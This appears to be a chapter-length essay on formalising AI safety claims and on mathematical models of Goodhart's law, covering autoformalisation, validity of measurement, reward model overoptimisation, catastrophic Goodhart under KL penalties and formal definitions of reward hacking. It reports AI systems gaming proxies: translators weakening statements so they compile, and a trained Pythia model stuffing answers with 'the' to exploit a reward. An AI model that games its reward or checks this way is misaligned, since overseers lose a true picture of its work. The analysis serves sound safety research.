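An AI system may produce weak translations because they are easier to prove. The instructions to the AI in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) describe this as the main way autoformalisation fails. They forbid the AI to drop a condition, prove a weaker result or build the conclusion into a definition, and tell it to leave a proof unfinished if the faithful statement is too hard to prove. Human theorists can also build a conclusion into a definition. If we define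 a proxy as "flawed" when optimising it eventually harms the goal, we can prove that optimising any flawed proxy eventually harms the goal without learning anything about proxies.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often translations go wrong, using 227 statements from university textbooks on algebra, analysis and topology. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled, meaning Lean accepted it as well formed, and two language models from different companies each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On a random sample of translations by another system, this criterion agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

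An agent built on GPT-5.2 had search tools and access to Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2 per cent of the statements, but only 57.7 per cent met the criterion. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections. In one of these cases, the original theorem was that a group of matrices contains the identity matrix. The translation required only that the set be closed under products and inverses, and Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but does not contain the identity.

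Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for about 95 per cent of the statements, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83 per cent for each. Two AI models reviewed the 54 rejections and classed only four as real translation errors. This is weaker evidence than the human review, because one of the reviewers, Opus 5.5, was judging some of its own work and nobody checked the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

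As translators improve, finding their remaining mistakes becomes harder. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 per cent of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of unfaithful ones. If 30 per cent of all translations are unfaithful, 79 per cent of the rejected ones are unfaithful. If only 1 per cent of all translations are unfaithful, that share falls to 8 per cent, and anyone checking the rejections spends most of their effort on faithful translations.

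Textbook mathematics is becoming easier to translate as well as to prove, and the bottleneck is shifting towards judging translations reliably. Formalising AI safety is harder because many of its ideas have no settled meaning. Researchers disagree about what an optimiser is, so no translation of "trained models may become optimisers" can be faithful to what all of them mean. A better translator could work out what each reading implies, but not which one captures the original worry.

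In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Hansen (2026) argues that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result concerns a method that would work on every text, so it doesn't prevent people from agreeing on what a particular theorem means.

Hansen also found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match its written proof of the Navier–Stokes result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, he still thinks the Lean code reflects a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If we only want to know whether a theorem is true, the formal statement has to match the written one, but the proofs can differ.

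The argument matters when we want to know why the theorem is true. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the written proof but had learned very little from it. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *After Math* (2026) that even a certified answer does not solve a problem until people have a proof they can understand and use. If a computer proved that a reward model would eventually cause harm, developers who could not follow the proof would not know which assumption to change. Checking that arguments match is harder than checking that statements match because, according to *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), the field has no precise, checkable definition of a faithful proof.

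### Robustness

Dropping assumptions one at a time can show which ones matter. The predator–prey equations given earlier balance when there are d/c prey and a/b predators. A pesticide that kills both species at rate k lowers the prey's growth rate, a, by k and raises the predators' death rate, d, by k. The balance moves to (d + k)/c prey and (a − k)/b predators, so the pesticide increases the number of prey. The philosopher Michael Weisberg uses this result, which ecologists call the Volterra principle, as an example of robustness. If we add crowding among the prey to the equations, the pesticide still increases their number, provided some predators survive. But the original equations also predict that the two populations will rise and fall forever, and this prediction fails with even a little crowding.

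In the explanation-writing example, the most convenient assumption is that the reward model gives no weight to length. Suppose instead that it subtracts c for each sentence, with c between 0 and 1, so that M = 12√n − cn. A system that maximises this proxy will write 36/c² sentences. With c = ½, it writes 144, and the answer is worth nothing to the reader. The true objective still falls for any c below 1, so the conclusion still holds. If even the smallest penalty for length removed the fall, that would count against the encoding. The true objective can also fall when the proxy doesn't neglect a drawback such as length. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's statistical model, strict selection can make the goal worse because the proxy's errors are occasionally very large.

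The philosopher William Wimsatt warned that agreement between models, which Levins relied on, is illusory if all the models share the assumption that produces the result. For example, every version above assumes diminishing returns, so their agreement is no evidence about tasks where returns do not diminish. False models can also agree on a false conclusion, so a model that passes this check still needs testing against data.

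### Prediction

A model should predict cases that its builders did not use, because a curve can fit ten measurements and still miss the eleventh. Researchers could estimate the constants in the example from answers of up to 25 sentences, where usefulness is still rising, and then predict a peak at 36 sentences. If usefulness were still rising at 100 sentences, this would count against the general claim that it rises and then falls. If it peaked at 80 instead, the result would fit the general claim but not this encoding.

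Researchers who change a model after a failed prediction need fresh data to test the new version. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) makes this a rule for psychological testing, because the new theory may otherwise fit only the peculiarities of the first sample. It also gives more weight to success on several very different predictions than on many similar ones. A model that predicts the best length for explanations of physics should therefore be tested on legal advice before more physics questions.

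A model may predict a result correctly but explain it wrongly. For example, if usefulness falls after 36 sentences because longer answers contain more mistakes, a model based on reading time would predict the fall as well as a model based on mistakes.

### Intervention

Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the supposed cause. If each sentence takes the reader k units of time, usefulness peaks at 36/k² sentences. Suppose k starts at 1, and researchers halve it by highlighting the important words so that people can read twice as fast. The peak should then move from 36 sentences to 144. If it stays at 36, reading time is probably not what makes long answers worse.

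The experiments by Zhang and colleagues include an intervention in which GPT-5.2 translated the same 227 statements with and without access to Lean's error messages. With the messages, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number that met the criterion for faithfulness rose from 45 to 127. Compiling is the proxy, and faithfulness is the true objective. The number of translations that compiled but failed the criterion also grew, from 9 to 76. Compiling therefore became a worse guide to faithfulness, but faithfulness still increased, so this is not an example of the true objective rising and then falling.

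Among runs with error messages in the same experiments, 82.9 per cent of those that took one or two steps were faithful, compared with 11.5 per cent of those that took 19 to 24. This could mean that extra steps reduce faithfulness, but nobody assigned the number of steps, and difficult statements probably take more of them. To find out, researchers would have to stop some runs early at random and compare the results.

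An intervention can mislead by changing more than its intended target. For example, highlighting meant to change reading time may also help people understand the answer, which would move the peak even if reading time did not matter. The result may also hold only for the system in the experiment.

### Measurement

All these data depend on measuring usefulness, which has no agreed standard to check a measurement against. Psychologists have the same problem with anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl describe how to study construct validity when no such standard exists. Construct validity is whether a measurement captures the concept it is named after. The researcher states how the concept should relate to other things and checks whether the scores follow that pattern. A test of anxiety should correlate with sweating under the threat of failure and with other people's ratings of tenseness. If it also correlated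 with social class and career plans, it might be measuring academic ambition instead.

The first standard for judging a measure need not remain the best one. People originally judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the feeling of heat, but thermometers were more consistent and fit better with the laws of physics, so we now trust them over our skin. Human ratings might similarly serve as a temporary standard for usefulness, but only if another measure proves to fit the wider pattern of evidence better.

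*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes measuring each of several traits by several methods. Different measures of one trait should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits do (discriminant validity). The measures in a 1934 study of schoolchildren failed both tests. When the children rated one another, ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably reflected a general impression of each child more than any particular trait.

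A test of "social intelligence" had a similar problem. Three of its parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the corresponding part of a test of mental alertness. The scores were therefore not evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability. Later researchers developed more complex statistical versions of this method, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that their calculations often fail to converge and that researchers disagree on the best specification.

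For the explanations, researchers could ask experts to rate usefulness and test whether readers can then solve a related problem. If the ratings fell after 36 sentences while readers kept getting better at solving the problem, that would count against the claim, because the experts might only have become impatient. The ratings should also correlate more strongly with readers' problem-solving than with, say, politeness.

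Agreement between similar methods is weak evidence. If researchers measured usefulness with a second reward model trained on the same human ratings as the first, both might give long answers higher scores, and the data would never show the fall in usefulness. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues do not treat agreement between their two AI judges as independent confirmation, even though one accepted nearly everything the other accepted. Even very different methods can share a bias that nobody has noticed. Critics of research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, have raised similar doubts about what the tests in that research measure.

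### When a test fails

If usefulness keeps rising all the way to 100 sentences, the idea may be wrong because leaving out the reader's effort does no harm here. The encoding may be wrong because experienced readers skim long answers, which lowers the effort per sentence. Or the measurement may be wrong because the experts are rewarding length. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same ambiguity in psychology, where a failed prediction may count against the theory, the test or the design of the experiment.

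Checking the measurement first makes sense because the other checks that use data depend on it. If expert ratings and readers' problem-solving both keep rising, biased ratings are a less likely explanation. Researchers can then make reading more costly, for example by charging people for each minute. If the peak now appears, the mechanism is real and the encoding probably had the wrong cost. If there is still no peak, the mechanism is in doubt.

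When a prediction fails, its robustness across encodings helps to decide how far the failure counts against the idea itself. If only one encoding predicted a fall, its failure is little evidence against the others. If every plausible encoding predicted one and the measurements are sound, the failure is strong evidence against the idea. Its defenders can always propose another encoding, but they then need new data to test it. Cronbach and Meehl argue that if someone keeps a claim through repeated failures, the concept is too loosely defined to produce predictions anyone can check.

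## Statistical models of Goodhart's law

Taller people tend to be better at basketball, so a coach might use height as a proxy for ability. Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses this example to introduce four ways a proxy can fail. Manheim and Garrabrant later described them more formally.

In regressional Goodhart, choosing by an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors. Height, for example, is an imperfect proxy for basketball ability. A random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably play worse than the best professional, who according to Garrabrant was only 6 feet 3 inches. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy reaches values where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk.

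In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. A person who wants to be taller might take up basketball after noticing that good players are tall, which will improve their game without making them taller. In adversarial Goodhart, other people manipulate the proxy for their own aims, as when aspiring professional players lie about their height. Garrabrant considers this the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original observation about monetary policy.

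The models in this section capture regressional Goodhart and part of extremal Goodhart. They mostly represent optimisation as selection from a fixed set of options. Causal Goodhart does not arise under pure selection, because it requires intervening to change the proxy. For example, a scout who picks tall people is not trying to make anyone taller. The models also leave out adversarial Goodhart, because they include no one who knows about the proxy or reacts to it.

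The variants can be hard to tell apart in data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe a reward model that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting by its score would produce longer answers that are no better. They expect this causal failure to look much like regressional failure in their experiments, so a statistical model could fit the results without identifying the cause.

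### The best of a hundred

In the additive model introduced earlier, each option has a true score G, a discrepancy ξ and a measured score M = G + ξ. A chooser keeps only the options with M above a threshold m, and the theorems describe what happens to G among these options as m rises. Picking the option with the highest M out of n is similar, and increasing n is like raising the threshold.

Suppose G and ξ are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution. The largest of 100 draws is about 2.51 on average. M has a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 100 options by M has an expected M of about 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. G and ξ contribute equally to this, so the expected G is about 1.77. The proxy overstates the quality of the chosen option by a factor of two, but choosing by it still helps a great deal, because a random option would have an expected G of 0 and choosing by G itself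 would give only 2.51.

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, because one can "just use Bayes". Here, that means halving every score. This gives an accurate estimate of G and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the option with the highest score is still the best choice.

Now suppose the discrepancy follows a standard Cauchy distribution instead. Its curve is also bell-shaped, but for large x the chance of exceeding x is about 1/(πx). A standard Cauchy variable exceeds 46 about 0.7 per cent of the time, while a standard normal variable exceeds 5 less than once in three million draws. The highest-scoring of 100 options now has a median M of about 46. (Its expected M does not exist, because a Cauchy variable has no mean.) Its expected G is only about 0.06, so selection barely raises G even though the winning score is much higher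 than before.

Bayesian reasoning now changes the ranking of options too. An option's expected G rises with its score to a peak of about 0.75, at a score near 2.5, and then falls back towards zero. Somebody who knew the distributions would therefore prefer an option with a score of 2.5 to one with a score of 46.

The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high score. With two normal variables, a total of 10 is about 72 billion times as likely to come from G = 5 and ξ = 5 as from G = 0 and ξ = 10. With a Cauchy discrepancy, G = 0 and ξ = 10 is about 70,000 times as likely as G = 5 and ξ = 5. A high score in the normal case usually requires both a good option and a lucky error, but in the Cauchy case one huge error is usually enough.

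A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

### Errors that are independent of the goal

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out how the outcome depends on the tails. In their simplest case, G is uniform between 0 and 1, and the discrepancy is exponential, with a chance e^(−λx) of exceeding x. Once the threshold m is above 1, an option with goal value g passes with probability e^(−λ(m − g)). Raising m further multiplies every option's chance by the same factor, so the mix of options that pass does not change. For λ = 10, the expected goal rises to 0.90 and stays there as m increases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart, because further optimisation is useless but not harmful.

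The damage is greater when the discrepancy follows a power law, with density proportional to x^(−β) above some minimum, so that a larger β means a lighter tail. As the threshold rises, the expected goal first increases and then falls back towards 0.5, its average before any selection. The correlation between M and G among the selected options also becomes negative, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong Goodhart. For example, let β be 3.5 and the threshold be 2. An option with G = 0 needs a discrepancy of 2 or more to pass, and such discrepancies average 3.33, so M averages 3.33. An option with G = 1 needs a discrepancy of only 1 or more, and such discrepancies average 1.67, so M averages 2.67. Among the options that pass, those with lower G therefore tend to have higher M.

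If the goal and the discrepancy both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. When the goal does, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top options approaches 1, and the proxy becomes an excellent guide. When the discrepancy does, optimisation eventually does harm, but perhaps only after very strict selection. In one of the paper's examples, the discrepancy's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, and the density exponents are 3.5 for the discrepancy and 7 for the goal. The correlation becomes negative only when the chooser keeps about one option in four million. With a bounded goal and the same ratio of standard deviations, it becomes negative at roughly one in a few hundred.

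In all these cases, the error is independent of the goal, so selection cannot do worse on average than choosing at random, because an option with a higher G needs less luck to pass any given threshold. Too much selection can still lose the gains of moderate selection. Many worries about AI concern systems that do worse than random choice, and the additive model can represent these only if the error depends on the goal.

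### Errors that depend on the goal

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the discrepancy depends on G. Its mean is zero and its variance is the same at every value of G, but its tail is heavier for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of G falls without limit. A developer could therefore confirm that a proxy is unbiased and equally noisy for good and bad options and still miss the problem.

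El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose users come to prefer whatever they have recently seen. The proxy underestimates this effect but has a correlation of 0.8 with the true objective across 100,000 candidate algorithms. The candidate with the best proxy score has a true score of 986, while the best available true score is 56,539. They do not regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how a mistake about one feature of the users, with no random noise added to the score, can produce a very large error in the option that the proxy ranks first.

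Dependence can also cause Goodhart failures without heavy tails. Garrabrant describes two correlated normal variables, M and G, restricted to points inside a circle, say one of radius 10 centred on zero. Moderate selection on M also raises G because the two are correlated. Extreme selection finds points with M close to 10, where the circle forces G close to 0 despite the correlation. This is extremal Goodhart, and it occurs even though neither variable can exceed 10.

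Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish whether the proxy still correlates with the goal from what happens to the goal. They define four outcomes.

| Outcome | Correlation among selected options | Expected goal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum, or without limit | The goal has a heavier power-law tail than an independent discrepancy |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum, or without limit | Both are normal, and the goal varies more |
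| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum | The goal lies between 0 and 1, with an independent exponential discrepancy |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum | A heavy-tailed discrepancy that is largest for poor options |

"Strong" means something different here than in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows an independent power law, the correlation becomes negative, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang count as strong. But the expected goal approaches 0.5 rather than its minimum of 0, so the newer definition counts this case as only weak.

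For the normal case, let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c the covariance between them, which is positive when they tend to be high together. At high thresholds,

E[G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

If a = 4 and b = 1, the expected goal is about 0.8m when G and ξ are independent, 0.71m when c = 1, and m when c = −1. Positive covariance lowers the expected goal here because the discrepancy then accounts for more of a high score.

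The fraction in the formula is the covariance between G and M divided by the variance of M, which is the slope of the ordinary regression line that predicts the goal from the proxy. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which guarantees a positive slope. But when both are normal, the proxy only needs to correlate positively with the goal over all options for stricter selection to keep raising the average goal value. The correlation among the selected options still vanishes, because their proxy scores all lie just above the threshold and differ too little to predict G well.

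The normal model is therefore optimistic in assuming that a line fitted to ordinary options remains correct for the most extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give a physical example where a similar assumption fails. The relationship between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so a rule that is correct at low altitudes gives wrong answers higher up.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, G is exponential with mean 1, and poor options tend to have the largest errors. Specifically, an option with goal value G has a discrepancy above x with probability

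exp(−G((x/η)^(β−1) − 1)),

where η is the smallest possible discrepancy. Over all options, the discrepancy then has a power-law density with exponent β, and its chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x^(β−1). At high thresholds, the expected goal is approximately (η/m)^(β−1). With η = 1 and m = 20, this is about 0.011 for β = 2.5 and 0.0025 for β = 3, compared with 1 before selection. Choosing by the proxy is now far worse than choosing at random.

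Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a lighter tail does more harm here, the reverse of what happens with independent errors. Their conclusion holds only at high thresholds. At m = 10, some options still pass because G is large. The exact values there are about 0.07 for β = 2.5 and 0.14 for β = 3, so the heavier tail does more harm.

The conclusion also depends on how one measures optimisation pressure. A threshold of 20 keeps about 1.1 per cent of options when β = 2.5 but only 0.25 per cent when β = 3, so selection is stricter in the second case. If the chooser keeps the top one in a thousand, the expected goal is about 0.001 for both values of β. The harm comes from the dependence between the goal and the error, and the weight of the tail makes almost no difference when the same fraction is selected.

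### How a KL penalty can fail

Developers use a KL penalty to keep a policy close to its starting point, where they hope the reward model is accurate enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. For any average score, however high, and any positive KL divergence, however small, there is a policy that exceeds that score and stays within that divergence.

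The proof constructs such a policy. It behaves almost exactly like the starting policy, but with probability c/t it gives a response that scores above some very large number t. These responses alone add at least c to the average score, because (c/t) × t = c. The KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) · ln((c/t)/P(M > t)),

where P(M > t) is the starting policy's chance of scoring above t.

Suppose that c = 10 and that M has a heavy tail, with P(M > t) = 1/t³. With t = 1,000, the new policy raises the chance of an extreme score from one in a billion to 1 per cent. This adds about 15 to the average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, the average rises by about the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0003. If M instead has a light tail, with P(M > t) = e^(−t), the average rises by about 10 and the divergence is about 10 for both values of t. Under a heavy tail,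 extreme scores are common enough that making them slightly more common adds very little KL divergence.

With t = 1,000,000, the policy responds as it did before in all but one case in 100,000. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the true objective hardly changes. A second theorem shows that when G is light-tailed, its average cannot move far while the KL divergence stays near zero. The proxy can therefore grow without limit while the true objective stays near its starting value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning only that optimisation does not improve the true objective.

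The theorem applies to language models because a response's score depends only on the finished text. A policy can therefore make every high-scoring text more likely by the same factor, and there are always probabilities for the individual words that produce this result.

Light-tailed, independent errors give a much better outcome. The optimal policy then multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(M/k), where k is the weight of the KL penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Since M = G + ξ, this factor equals e^(G/k) times e^(ξ/k), and under independence e^(ξ/k) does not affect the distribution of G. Reducing the penalty therefore raises the average value of G, without limit if G has no upper bound. With heavy-tailed errors, no optimal policy exists, because some other policy always scores higher with a negligible KL penalty.

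Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for selection above a threshold, so the failure is not limited to KL divergence. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the goal's expected value returns to its pre-selection average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of the goal and its tail falls faster than every exponential, the goal's expected value rises as far as the goal's range allows.

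Without independence, the second result can fail even when the errors are light-tailed and unbiased. In a counterexample, the goal G is a standard normal variable, and the proxy is exact except when G lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. Almost every option with a very high score then comes from this noisy range. As the score rises, the expected value of G approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because within the noisy range a higher G still makes a high score more likely. Their conclusion still holds, since the expected value does not grow without limit.

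The KL theorem also proves only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that in ordinary training, the score and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might allow performance on the goal to improve. They think failure is more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed value, as some do, because once the average score is high, the policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its other answers good. They support this with a simple model, not a proof.

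Kwa and colleagues also tried to produce the failure by training Pythia 1B, a small language model, using a common reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO and a KL penalty that targeted a fixed divergence. A reward model served as the true objective, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how many times the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text but used "the" more than normal. Later it filled its answers with the word, and the proxy rose above one billion. So training can find such policies, at least when experimenters build an easy exploit into the reward. Capping the reward would have prevented this result, as the researchers acknowledge.

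Capping the reward can cause its own problems when the true objective is heavy-tailed. Financial returns, for example, include occasional huge gains and losses. A trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to keep a loss beyond the cap from growing.

### The tails of real reward models

Whether this failure threatens real training depends on the errors of real reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two, a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one called Starling 7B-alpha. They could not measure the errors directly without the true objective, so they measured the models' scores. If the scores are light-tailed, the errors probably are too, since heavy-tailed errors would have to be cancelled by equally extreme values of the true objective.

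The small model's scores were approximately normal on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear from the plots whether the tail was heavy in the technical sense. On 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, Starling's scores were approximately normal. The Llama texts are more relevant because developers start reinforcement learning from a language model, not from random tokens.

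A sample of n responses reveals little about events much rarer than one in n. Keeping only the top fraction p of responses produces a KL divergence of ln(1/p), so 16,000 samples cover selection up to a divergence of about 9.7. A divergence of 20 corresponds to keeping only the best response in about 485 million.

To look further into the tail, Kwa and colleagues ran a search that repeatedly changed individual tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored only 2.24, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it (log-probability about −1,340). A policy that used this sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama but raise the average score by less than 0.03. Keeping only the best of every 630,000 or so ordinary responses would raise the score far more for the same divergence.

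The search therefore found none of the easily reached, extreme scores that the theorem requires. But it covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a stronger search might find higher scores. It also tested only two reward models, both small by current standards, so the results do not show that reward models in general have light-tailed scores.

The theorems are also difficult to test because a language model with a maximum response length can produce only finitely many texts, so its scores have a highest value and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a score as effectively heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range and the score can become large enough. A testable claim would have to state that range, for example by specifying that the tail follows a power law down to events with a probability of one in a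 million.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are much more pessimistic. They argue that limited data, limited model size and imperfect training guarantee some discrepancy between what developers intend and what a system does, even without badly chosen objectives. They think strong Goodhart is plausibly the default, because the discrepancy is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. Since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, they call for limiting how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

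Their argument shows that a discrepancy exists, but in the theorems the harm depends on the discrepancy's tail and its relationship with the goal, which general facts about machine learning do not determine. Kwa and colleagues measured light tails, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic assumption. It is not strong evidence of safety, because they did not measure dependence and say that independence seems to fail in practice.

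Gao and colleagues had already seen true performance fall as optimisation continued, which should not happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the likely explanation, since optimising for errors may favour features of a response that people dislike, such as padding. They also allow that the reward models in the earlier experiment may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

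### What the models add and leave out

Statistical models turn Goodhart's law into a condition on the tails of the distributions of the goal and of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, and on how the two are related. A developer who reports only the correlation between proxy and goal over ordinary options leaves out information needed to predict the result of optimizing the proxy.

Dependence between the errors and the goal is much harder to measure than the tail of the scores. Measuring it requires the true value of the options with the highest proxy scores, which are the rarest and often the hardest to judge. Without such data, a defender of the theory can excuse any failed prediction, such as a fall in the goal when the scores look light-tailed, by saying that the errors must have depended on the goal. Experiments in which the true objective is known can test that explanation directly.

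The models also treat the discrepancy as fixed before anyone starts to optimise. This is reasonable for a program that picks the best of 1,000 responses from an unchanged language model, but less so for the h-index, because scientists can change how they publish once committees start to use it. A model with dependence could describe the scores after people had learned to game them, since the least deserving candidates may then have the most inflated scores. But it could not predict how much people would change their behaviour, because it doesn't represent what they want or the effort and risk of manipulating their scores.

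Gao and colleagues make a similar point about AI. They did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial Goodhart, because the language models they used were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They warn that the patterns they found may not hold for systems that can do this.

This omission affects the case that gave the law its name. Suppose a central bank in 1970 had known the exact distribution of the discrepancy between each monetary aggregate and national income. The bank could have used the additive model to estimate how much of each aggregate's good record was probably luck, but not to predict how borrowers and lenders would respond once one of those aggregates became a target.

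## Models of Goodhart's law for an acting agent

A program that trades, cleans rooms or manages an electricity grid can raise its proxy by changing the world. Several research groups have therefore modelled Goodhart's law with an agent that chooses among policies. They define failure differently, and each result depends on an assumption that a developer would have to check.

### Leaving something out

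In the Greek story, King Midas wishes that everything he touches will turn to gold, and starves because his food does too. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats this as a problem of incomplete instructions. In the paper's model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, such as the amount of gold and the amount of food, and a person's utility rises with every attribute. The person tells a robot about only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step to raise a proxy that depends only on those.

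The attributes compete for limited resources. Formally, a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. Once the robot reaches this limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. If it settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective must be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one in its objective, and score higher. Similarly, Midas's wish includes gold but omits food, and he loses his food because an apple cannot be both golden and edible.

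Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. If the system raises these two together, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, then falls to about 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero.

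The final loss here is small, but the main theorem concerns losses without limit. These require an omitted attribute that can fall very far. They also require that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (In the exact version, the possible states at or above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set.)

A simpler website shows why the second condition matters. Let r be revenue and w well-being, with utility r + w. If the limit is w ≤ 10 − r², raising revenue from 0 to 10 lowers well-being from 10 to −90 and utility from 10 to −80. If the limit is w ≤ 10 − r/2, the same rise in revenue lowers well-being only to 5, and utility rises to 15. Utility keeps growing as revenue rises further, even though well-being keeps falling. The proxy leaves out well-being in both cases, but with the squared term each extra unit of revenue lowers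 well-being by more than the last.

The theorem holds for any method of optimisation, but it assumes that the proxy always rewards more of each attribute it includes. If the designers of the original website stopped rewarding revenue and engagement above 5 units each, the system would gain nothing by going past the best state, but the designers would have to know that 5 was the right place to stop.

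Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy instead. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. At the original website's starting point, revenue is seven times as sensitive as well-being, so it belongs in the proxy. When all four attributes stand at 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop. If designers keep putting the most sensitive attributes in the proxy, utility is guaranteed to rise until the sensitivities are equal, provided the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. If the robot could waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

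The harm also disappears if the robot holds every omitted attribute constant. But someone would then have to identify those attributes, which is the original problem.

### When a proxy can be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. The pair is unhackable if raising the expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return. These definitions make no assumption about shared resources.

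"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because a plan with a higher proxy reward never has a lower true reward. Any plan that scores 2 on this proxy cleans at least two rooms, while any plan that scores 1 cleans one or two, and any plan that scores 0 cleans at most one.

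A proxy can also go wrong by ignoring differences in value. A reward of 1 for each room cleaned is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two rooms, but the proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning the other two.

These results assume that the robot follows a definite plan. If it can also leave some choices to chance, an unhackable pair can become hackable. For example, when the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, cleaning the attic and the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Cleaning the attic every time and the bedroom one time in ten scores 1.1 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

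Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent may choose any policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same expected return. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. Both returns are therefore linear functions of the same frequencies. The possible frequencies fill a solid region, and from a point inside it the agent can move a little in every direction. Unless one return is constant or both increase in exactly the same direction, some small move raises one and lowers the other.

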